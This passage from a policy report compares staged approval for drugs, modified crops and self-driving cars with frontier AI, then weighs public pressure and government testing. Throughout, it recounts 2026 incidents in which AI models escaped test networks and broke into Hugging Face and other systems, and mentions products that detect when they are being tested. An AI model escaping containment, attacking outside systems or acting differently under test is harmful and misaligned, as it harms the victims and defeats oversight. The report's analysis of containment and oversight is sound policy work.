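Even the largest phase misses rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a particular side effect, researchers can use the rule of three to rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. Companies therefore keep studying drugs after approval, in what the FDA calls Phase 4.

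### Genetically modified crops

Directive 2001/18, the European Union's main law on releasing genetically modified organisms, sets out a "step-by-step" principle. A developer of a modified crop may reduce containment and plant on a larger scale only if the results of the previous step indicate that the next one is safe.

Work starts in laboratories and closed greenhouses, under national rules on contained use. To plant outdoors, the developer sends a risk assessment to the national authority, which normally has 90 days to decide. The authority can set conditions to keep the trial confined, such as a minimum distance from related crops, removal of flowers before they shed pollen, and checks for stray plants in later seasons. The trial shows how the plant behaves in real soil and weather, and whether it affects insects or crosses with nearby plants.

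For market approval, the European Food Safety Authority reviews the company's data and gives a scientific opinion. The European Commission then proposes a decision and the member states vote on it. An approval for food or animal feed lasts ten years, after which the company must apply again.

The EU adopted its first directive on such releases in 1990, before anyone sold a modified crop in Europe. It created this system without a disaster to prompt it, and carried over much of the caution biologists had shown about recombinant DNA.

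The last step is also political. Since 2015, EU member states have been able to ban the growing of a modified crop for reasons other than safety, and Europe's farmers grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize. An AI company might fear that it too could pass every test and still be unable to sell its product. That risk comes from the final vote, and a government could adopt the earlier stages without that vote.

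Confinement in the field can fail too. In 2006, five years after field trials of LibertyLink 601 ended, traces of this unapproved genetically modified rice turned up in ordinary American rice. Investigators never established how it got there. It doesn't seem to have harmed anyone's health, but export markets closed, and in 2011 its owner, Bayer, agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

### Self-driving cars

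California set up its permit system under a 2012 law, before any self-driving car had killed anyone. In December 2016 Uber refused to apply for a permit, and the state revoked its test cars' registrations. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit.

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, had been watching a video on her phone.

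The investigators mainly blamed the safety driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. California's rules might not have saved Herzberg, since they also relied on a safety driver. AI companies that count on staff to respond to alerts have a similar weakness.

California adopted its current autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), sets out the order of the stages. The details below come from the DMV's two sets of rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

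| Stage | What the company may do | What it needs first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled conditions, such as a closed track | Drive off public roads, in conditions as close as practicable to those of later use | No permit | The company |
| Testing with a driver | Use public roads with a trained person at the wheel and no paying passengers | Controlled tests, a safety case and proof that it can pay $5 million in damages | DMV |
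| Driverless testing | Use public roads with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 test miles with a driver | DMV |
| Driverless deployment | Offer the cars for ordinary use | 50,000 driverless test miles, a safety case and the company's own certification that the cars are safe | DMV |

California requires autonomous heavy trucks to drive 500,000 test miles at each of the two testing stages. It also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The state can have outside experts check the safety case. The federal government only encourages companies to submit safety assessments and doesn't approve them, according to the law firm Covington's guide, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

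Meeting the mileage requirement shows basic competence but not much more. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car crashes less than about once every 17,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly every 500,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it kills no more often than human drivers do. No company could drive that far before release, so the DMV also has to monitor the cars afterwards.

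California's DMV has twice had to withdraw permission from a leading company. One case began in October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

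In November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones where people were working, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The company had already suspended its freeway service, and it is still allowed to operate on ordinary streets. Land Line also reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving self-driving vehicles recorded in California that year, but without each company's mileage, this doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive worse than others.

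The Waymo ban is a good model for AI in one respect. The DMV moved the company back one step, only in the setting where it had found a problem, instead of having to shut down the whole service or do nothing.

These rules may change soon. The Teamsters union sued to have them repealed days before the DMV issued its first permits to test self-driving trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Developers had concentrated on Texas while California still banned the trucks (Dnistran, *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*). In February 2026, a congressional committee voted 12–11 to advance a bill that would override state rules (Fox News, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). A separate bill on trucks, released in May, would let manufacturers certify their own systems using a safety case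 (FreightWaves, *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*).

### How AI compares

Drug trials work partly because the pill that patients buy is normally the same one that volunteers took. The EU likewise approves a particular genetic modification. An AI developer, however, may change a model's training, instructions, tools and filters between testing and release, and again a week after release.

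California's rules for self-driving cars are a better guide here. They allow for software changes, and even require companies to commit to the updates needed for safety. But Covington counts seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, including a higher level of automation and new days of operation. A company that wants to deploy its cars in new conditions must drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. A similar list for AI agents might include live internet access, new tools, weaker safeguards and longer periods of work without supervision.

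Harm from AI is harder to measure than harm from a drug or a car. A trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, and a crash is usually obvious. A break-in by an AI model can go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic's January case did. Drugs and crops also can't recognise a test, but cars can be programmed to. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests with diesel cars that detected the tests and ran cleaner during them. Researchers caught the company by measuring exhaust on the open road. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's test results with records of its real use.

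Whether a company can recall an AI model depends on how it released the model. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the GPT-4o update from its own computers, which is faster than a drug recall. An open-weight model is more like the LibertyLink rice, since nobody can collect every copy. It would make sense to require much stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model online.

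AI is easier to test independently than the products in these precedents. The FDA mostly reviews trials that companies design and pay for. The EU reviews the company's file, and the DMV relies heavily on the company's test miles and reports, which is why the missing Cruise video mattered. A government can test an AI model directly, in days or weeks and without risk to human volunteers, as the UK AI Security Institute already does. But the tester needs access from the developer and has to contain the model during the test. The institute's own test of Mythos 5 led to unauthorised actions online.

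### Proposals to copy drug approval

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed that developers of the most capable general models should have to pass approval gates by proving that their models are safe. Regulators would have access to the models and the evidence, industry fees would help pay for the work, and checks would continue throughout a model's life. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the American AI Now Institute, draws on discussions with experts. The institute thinks the FDA's power to keep a product off the market makes companies produce good evidence, though it doesn't treat the agency as a ready-made blueprint.

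Critics' first objection is that testing in stages takes too long. Phases 2 and 3 of drug trials alone can take six years, while open-weight AI models may be only four months behind the frontier. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the supply of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. Others reply that the number of new drugs was already falling before the amendments and also fell in other countries. Drug trials are slow mainly because researchers have to wait to see how a drug affects people. Many AI tests take hours, so an AI regulator could require the same order of stages but make them shorter.

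A similar objection concerns cost. Estimates for bringing one new drug to market run from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion, including the cost of failures, and a burden like that would favor the largest AI companies over smaller ones. But most of that money pays for trials on people and for the years of waiting. A rule limited to frontier models would also exempt most small developers, because few can afford to train one.

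The objection that models keep changing and have no single purpose is harder to answer. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, while people use the same AI model to write poems and to repair hospital software. The FDA does have a way to handle changes to medical devices that contain AI. A company can submit a plan that describes future updates and how it will test them, and if the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. This works when the company can predict the changes, so it is less helpful for a new frontier model whose abilities surprise its developer.

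Approval "before sale" would also come too late to prevent accidents like those of 2026, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's checks throughout a model's life matter. The closest equivalent to the FDA's 30-day review before human trials would be a check before a developer first connects a model to anything outside a closed network. OpenAI has similarly proposed that developers produce safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run.

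### Laws that followed disasters

Governments have sometimes required testing in stages before any disaster, so AI companies could face compulsory stages without one. Both American drug laws followed a disaster, but the EU's rules for crops and California's first rules for cars didn't. California approved its rules for driverless testing in February 2018, a few weeks before Herzberg died.

Famous cases exaggerate the pattern. Historians write about sulfanilamide because so many people died, and far fewer write about a law that passed quietly and prevented harm. Disasters that produced no such law are also easy to forget. Nearly eight years after Herzberg's death, Congress had still not passed a national framework for self-driving cars. To measure the pattern, someone would have to list all the laws that require testing in stages and all the comparable disasters, then count how often one followed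 the other.

In both drug cases, legislation was already before Congress. According to FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law History*, the first version of the 1938 Act reached the Senate in 1933. Supporters had been arguing over the details for four years when the sulfanilamide deaths occurred, and President Roosevelt signed the Act about eight months later.

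## Whether public pressure changes what companies release

After the sulfanilamide deaths, Congress passed a law that drug companies had to obey. Even without a law, public anger might change what an AI company does if the company fears losing customers, staff or its reputation. Most Americans say in polls that they want AI tested before release and developed more slowly, but it is much harder to show that their views have changed how any company tests.

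### What people tell pollsters

In September 2025 a polling firm asked 2,000 American adults whether AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. Seventy-six per cent said yes and 12 per cent said no, according to Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). Demand Progress is an advocacy group, but other pollsters get similar results. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of 1,007 likely voters supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13 per cent opposed it. That survey took place on 10 and 11 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

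People don't want the companies to do this testing alone. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey that let people choose more than one kind of tester. In it, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48 per cent wanted the government to and 37 per cent wanted each company to.

The best poll taken after the summer's disclosures is probably Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026. It found that 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. When asked about pace, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

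Other polls also find more support for slowing AI than for stopping it, a result CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports in its headline. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent thought slowing AI would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Campaigners, however, have found majorities for a full pause. Just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for one. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of likely voters supported a bill to halt advanced AI development until regulators had written rules, in a September 2026 poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress.

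None of these questions mentions closed networks. Someone who wants AI tested before release might accept a test on the live internet, or might be horrified to learn that companies run such tests.

### Opinion before and after July

If the attack on Hugging Face had turned the public against AI, polls from before and after it should differ. Several pollsters have asked whether AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure for February. YouGov (2026) asked in early May, and a second YouGov (2026) poll asked a similar question three weeks later. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published their poll in October, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

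| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% | 65% |

The six-point fall in YouGov's figure over three weeks probably doesn't reflect a change in public opinion. The early May answers add up to 100 per cent, so that poll seems to have had no "unsure" option. The last column removes this difference by leaving out everyone without a view, and it shows no rise after July. If anything it shows a fall, but I wouldn't read much into that because pollsters use different samples and wording.

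Polls that repeat the same question are easier to compare. In April 2025, 44 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 the figure was 55 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September, after the break-ins, it was 53 per cent. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, which could easily be chance in samples of this size.

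The public had soured on AI months before OpenAI and Anthropic took their test networks offline, and these numbers barely changed after the summer's events. If public opinion influenced the companies' decisions, it was probably because more people were paying attention, which these questions don't measure.

### What the polls leave out

Polls are poor at measuring how much people care. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters which issues were very important to their vote in that autumn's congressional elections. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, with 44 per cent calling it very important, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. A politician could reasonably conclude that most voters want AI regulated but few will base their vote on it.

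Poll answers also depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing to 78 per cent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. In the same survey, 57 per cent preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI rules. When the alternative was a data centre with safety rules, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent. The institute correctly concludes that support for oversight holds across different wordings, but its panel consisted of people who had signed up to take online surveys.

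Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that 69 per cent of those Quinnipiac surveyed also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and that nobody knows how they would rank this against safety. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73 per cent put safe development first and 23 per cent chose staying ahead. Even so, very few people have to give anything up to answer a poll, so choosing safety in one is much easier than cancelling a subscription.

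The companies also influence the public. By the time of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some respondents who said slowing down would be good may have been agreeing with the companies rather than putting pressure on them.

### How to tell whether pressure worked

A company that changes course after a protest may have been about to do so anyway. A case is good evidence of public influence if it meets four conditions:

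- The change followed the pressure closely enough for the pressure to be a plausible cause.
- The company gave the pressure as a reason.
- No law, cost or technical fault explains the change equally well.
- The change lasted after people stopped paying attention.

The company's own explanation is the weakest evidence of why it changed course, because companies like to say that they listen to customers and don't like to admit that a campaign forced them to act. Whether the change lasted shows how much the pressure achieved, not whether it caused the change. A company that quietly reverses itself a year later may still have made the original change because of pressure.

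### Four products that changed

On 15 November 2022 Meta released an online demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and meant to summarise research and write reference articles. Scientists quickly got it to invent papers by real authors and to write a confident history of bears in space. Meta took the demonstration down after three days, citing feedback. Galactica's website had warned from the start that the model could make things up, so the withdrawal followed ridicule from thousands of people rather than the discovery of a new fault.

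The demonstration was free, so Meta lost little by removing it. Meta left the model available for download, so anyone who wanted to misuse it still could. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented sources and became hugely popular. Public pressure led Meta to take down the demonstration but did not change what the industry was willing to release.

Microsoft's Recall is a better example for the critics. Microsoft announced this Windows feature in May 2024. It takes pictures of the user's screen every few seconds so an AI system can later find anything the user has seen. Security researchers who examined early copies found that it kept its records in a database that other software on the computer could read. On 7 June Microsoft said that it had heard "a clear signal" from users. It turned Recall off by default, encrypted the records and required users to prove their identity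 before opening them. Six days later it postponed the release, and most users could not get Recall until April 2025, when it was still off by default.

A technical fault partly explains this, but Microsoft had been about to ship Recall with that fault. I take political pressure more seriously as a rival explanation. Microsoft's president testified to Congress about the company's poor security the day it postponed Recall, and Britain's privacy regulator had already asked questions. Even so, outsiders found the problem, Microsoft fixed what they had complained about, and the fix lasted.

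Pressure can also push a company towards wider access. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users were attached to the older model's warmth, and some described its removal as losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and he later called the sudden removal a mistake. No law required the reversal, and cost can't explain it, since running an extra model uses computing power that OpenAI was short of.

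This may be the clearest success for public pressure of the four cases, and it restored GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had criticised for flattery only months before. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT about six months later, in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

The last case involved much more serious harm. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some of which appeared to show children. On 9 January X limited the image tool to paying subscribers, which angered critics further. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

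By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened a formal investigation that could end in a large fine. Legal threats explain the change at least as well as public anger does, although that anger helps explain why regulators moved so fast. In February, Reuters reporters found that, despite the limits, Grok would still make sexualised pictures of people after being told that those people had not consented.

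### Two campaigns about development and testing

The best-known attempt to change how companies develop AI was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

No laboratory agreed to pause. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, so it was hardly his stated reason. No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in those six months, but companies kept developing new ones. Google announced in May, seven weeks after the letter, that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk had founded xAI in March, the month the letter was published. The letter probably did more to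 interest politicians in AI than to slow its development.

A later campaign asked Google for something much smaller, a safety report on a new model. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and other companies promised governments to be open about how they test their most capable models. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, saying the release was experimental. After journalists and researchers complained, Google published a short report in mid-April and a fuller one later that month.

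The campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its promise. They asked Google to say what counted as a release, to commit to a timetable for its safety reports and to name the outsiders who tested its models. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

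Google published safety documents when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The campaign may have contributed, but Google didn't credit it, and California had already passed a law that would soon require such reports from large developers. The protest and the letter also came after Google had published the report they complained about, so the April criticism from the press and researchers is more likely to have sped up that report's release.

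Even if the public pressure had fully succeeded, it would have changed only when Google published a document. A company can publish its report on time and still run its tests on a poorly isolated network, and readers of the report might not notice.

| Case | Did the company give pressure as a reason? | Best rival explanation | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | Yes | The model was unreliable | The demonstration stayed down, but the model remained available |
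| Recall, 2024 | Yes | Scrutiny from Congress and regulators | Yes |
| GPT-4o's return, 2025 | Yes | Fear of losing subscribers, which is itself pressure | About six months |
| Grok's image tools, 2026 | Partly | Legal threats and national bans | In part, with gaps |
| Pause letter, 2023 | No company paused | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's report, 2025 | No | A new California law | Google reported promptly on its next major model |

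These are famous cases, and people remember a campaign better when a company gives in. They can't show how often pressure works.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Public pressure in 2026 was unusual because much of it came from inside the companies. The Straits Times reports that an Anthropic researcher publicly quit in early September over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Employees also backed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

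On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators in, whatever its rivals did.

Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything. Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and noted that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

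The promise about evaluators led to the clearest action. METR had been working inside Anthropic for a month when the essay appeared, so Anthropic was partly promising to continue something it had already started. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside groups, though these give less access than Altman pledged. Altman made his promise in direct reply to Amodei, a rival, so Amodei's essay is a likely cause. The attack on Hugging Face had also given OpenAI a good reason to want credible witnesses.

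The call to coordinate the pace has produced much less. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, but no rival is known to have agreed to a matching delay. At the White House in late September, technology executives accepted outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls, but President Trump continued to oppose slowing down. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but it cited the model's poor test results, not the essay, as the reason.

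It is hard to credit the employees' letter with a separate effect, because the chief executives were also responding to each other, to their own companies' accidents and to Washington, all within a few weeks. The similar titles suggest that staff and management were having the same argument. If a chief executive already agrees with his staff, a letter from them may mostly give him support for what he wants to do.

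### Who has leverage

Public pressure comes from groups with quite different powers. Ordinary citizens have the least influence over an AI company. Most of them can't withdraw anything the company needs, so they usually have to work through a government, as Cambridge residents did when their city council restricted Harvard's gene-splicing laboratory.

Companies respond quickly to customers, who can leave. But customers mostly ask for products that are more useful or more pleasant, as GPT-4o's admirers did, and they rarely know how a company tested those products. A business that gives an agent access to its files has a stronger interest in testing. A few large buyers could ask for proof of containment before signing a contract, which might achieve more than a petition with thousands of signatures.

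Employees know much more than outsiders, and a company can't easily replace its best researchers. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise nearly seven years later, in February 2025. Staff don't always push for caution. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days.

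Employees can fail to persuade executives even when they are right. Two OpenAI employees reportedly sent executives private emails warning about weak monitoring. Nobody outside the company knew about the problem, so executives had little to fear from ignoring the warnings.

Investors could press companies to avoid expensive accidents, but there is little sign that they have pressed for closed networks. Anthropic's shares rose on the morning it announced its pause on releases, which suggests that investors don't always punish caution.

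The organisations that the models broke into probably had the most direct effect. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, and the case led Anthropic to check its own tests. A victim has computer logs, a possible legal claim and a story that newspapers want, and a company can't easily say that the victim has misunderstood the technology. But victims can apply this pressure only after they have been harmed and have noticed the break-in.

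### What studies of other campaigns measured

Most research on public campaigns against companies has looked at boycotts. In a 1985 study, Monroe Friedman examined 90 American consumer boycotts from the 1970s and judged about 27 per cent of them at least partly successful. Brayden King, a sociologist, found in 2008 that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media coverage, and when their sales or reputation had already been falling. OpenAI's position in August 2026 fits this rather well, at least on reputation.

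In these studies, a concession is usually a company announcement, which may not change much. Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King reported in 2013 that companies facing boycotts put out more statements about their good deeds, particularly when the boycott drew attention. A company can therefore respond to pressure by improving its image without changing its practice. An AI company under pressure over testing, for example, could publish a longer safety report without changing how it tests.

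In a 2010 study, Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse used Indonesia's annual factory census to measure how wages changed during the 1990s campaigns against sweatshops that supplied Nike, Adidas and Reebok. Real wages rose considerably more in the targeted factories than in others. Some smaller factories closed, but the researchers found no significant loss of jobs overall.

This result matters for AI because ChatGPT users can't see how OpenAI configured a test network, just as shoppers can't tell from a pair of shoes what the factory workers earned. Campaigners sent people to look at the factories, and the brands could hardly deny what they found. Economists could then use a government census to check whether anything had changed. AI testing doesn't yet have outside inspections like these or comparable government data, although the embedded evaluators could become a form of inspection.

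### Visible faults and unseen tests

On the evidence so far, pressure works better on faults in a product than on testing that outsiders can't see. Anyone could screenshot Galactica's nonsense or Grok's pictures and check afterwards whether the company had fixed the problem. The companies also gave up fairly little by making the fixes. The pause letter asked companies to give up six months of progress in a race, and outsiders couldn't easily have verified that they had.

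Public pressure has more effect when outsiders are likely to learn of a fault. Suppose a company would lose $100 million in business if customers learned of one. If every user can see the fault, the company should be willing to spend nearly $100 million to avoid it. If the fault is a badly closed test network, and outsiders have a 1 in 20 chance of hearing about it, the expected loss is only $5 million. A company that cares only about its reputation would then not spend $10 million to close the network properly. A rule requiring companies to disclose every escape from a test network would raise that 1 in 20 chance, and so would a few outside evaluators who were free to publish.

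The decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic to take testing offline are weak evidence of public influence, though they look like an exception because they changed testing rather than a product. Both companies gave their models' intrusions as the reason, and those intrusions would explain the change even if nobody had protested. Google, Meta and xAI faced the same disapproving public and don't appear to have announced anything similar. The obvious difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic had traced serious break-ins to their own models. This comparison makes a general effect of public opinion unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an effect of publicity, because news coverage also concentrated on those two companies.

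A company with no known escape could provide better evidence. If campaigners demanded that Google or Meta train its agents offline, and the company did so, explained why and let an outsider confirm it, that would be the best evidence yet that pressure can change testing the public doesn't see. The evidence would be stronger if no relevant law was expected and similar companies that nobody had targeted kept training their agents online.

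Lawsuits over the 2026 break-ins may also force companies to hand over emails in which executives discussed what to do. Those emails should show whether the executives were worried about newspapers, customers, regulators or another escape. The outside evaluators at OpenAI could ask to see the reasons for any decision to reconnect. If OpenAI reconnects while the public is paying little attention, without better safeguards than it had in October 2026, public attention probably did more to keep it offline than the company said.

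## Whether governments can require isolation and testing

A law applies to every company it covers, even if public attention drifts away from OpenAI and Anthropic. But no government is known to have passed a law that specifically requires frontier developers to train or test on closed networks. Governments have instead collected promises, tested models by agreement and passed laws that mostly concern plans and reports.

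### Promises to test

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would test new models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons before release. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. There were no penalties for breaking the promises, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

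Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in evidence published by each company. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and question, agreed on about 76 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered every danger on the White House's list.

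The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this promise, 17 and 22.9 per cent. The higher one can't be right. Only five companies scored anything and none met more than two of the three conditions, so the average can't exceed 21 per cent.

A low score doesn't prove that a company was careless. Publishing details of its security might help a thief, and most of the promises didn't require the companies to publish anything. None of the 30 questions covers whether a company isolated its tests, because the White House hadn't asked companies to do so.

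The promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024 went further on paper. Sixteen companies agreed to assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each also agreed to publish its own limits on acceptable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't stay within them. In 2025 the non-profit SaferAI marked 12 of the resulting company policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and gave them scores from 8 to 35 per cent.

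Each company wrote its own limits, so a strict company could not be sure that its rivals would be equally strict. A company could also loosen its limits later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### Testing by agreement

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies choose to submit. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, under its earlier name. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, from DeepLearning.AI. These three agreed to supply versions of their models with few or no safeguards. The tests cover hacking, biological dangers and chemical weapons. CAISI can examine a model before release but cannot block its release.

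It is hard to find out much more. Details of the May agreements later disappeared from the department's website, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order to expand this voluntary testing. The government would get up to 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Agencies would write classified benchmarks to decide which models were good enough at hacking to qualify, NDTV Profit's *Trump Signs Order On AI Security, Stops Short Of Mandatory Tests* reports. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* points out. The administration finalised the detailed framework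 in August but hadn't published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it addressed isolation.

The government was already doing more than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and officials approved access one customer at a time, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI complied but said this shouldn't become the normal way to release a model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a shift of power from the companies to the government.

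The events of June are good evidence that a government can restrain two rival companies within two weeks without a new law. But officials were vetting customers, which could not have helped in July, when a GPT-5.6 model took part in the attack on Hugging Face from OpenAI's own test environment.

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on agreements with developers. They give it early access to some models, and it tests those models for dangerous abilities and checks how easily someone can get past their safeguards. It can tell a developer to fix a problem, or publish what it found, but it can't require access to a model or block a release.

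### A classified test

Governments can also provide closed networks. In 2024 Anthropic put Claude in a Top Secret environment so that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons, could test the model's knowledge of how to build them. Anthropic could not have done this properly alone, because its staff would have needed secret information to write the questions and recognise dangerous answers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting.

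NNSA kept its detailed findings secret but gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which they used to build a classifier that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests.

NNSA's testing of Claude is a useful but fairly narrow precedent for government test facilities. NNSA was testing the model's knowledge, and it began with a version that was already on sale. Testing whether an agent will attack other computers requires a far more realistic environment and should happen before release. Secrecy also prevents other developers from learning from the results.

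### The laws in December 2026

The main laws differ in what they require, but none is mainly about containment.

| Law | Main duty | Testing | Isolation | Reporting of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general models | Yes | No, though it requires adequate cybersecurity | Yes, without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | As the plan promises | Only if the plan promises it | Yes, normally within 15 days |
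| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | As the plan promises | Only if the plan promises it | Yes, within 72 hours |
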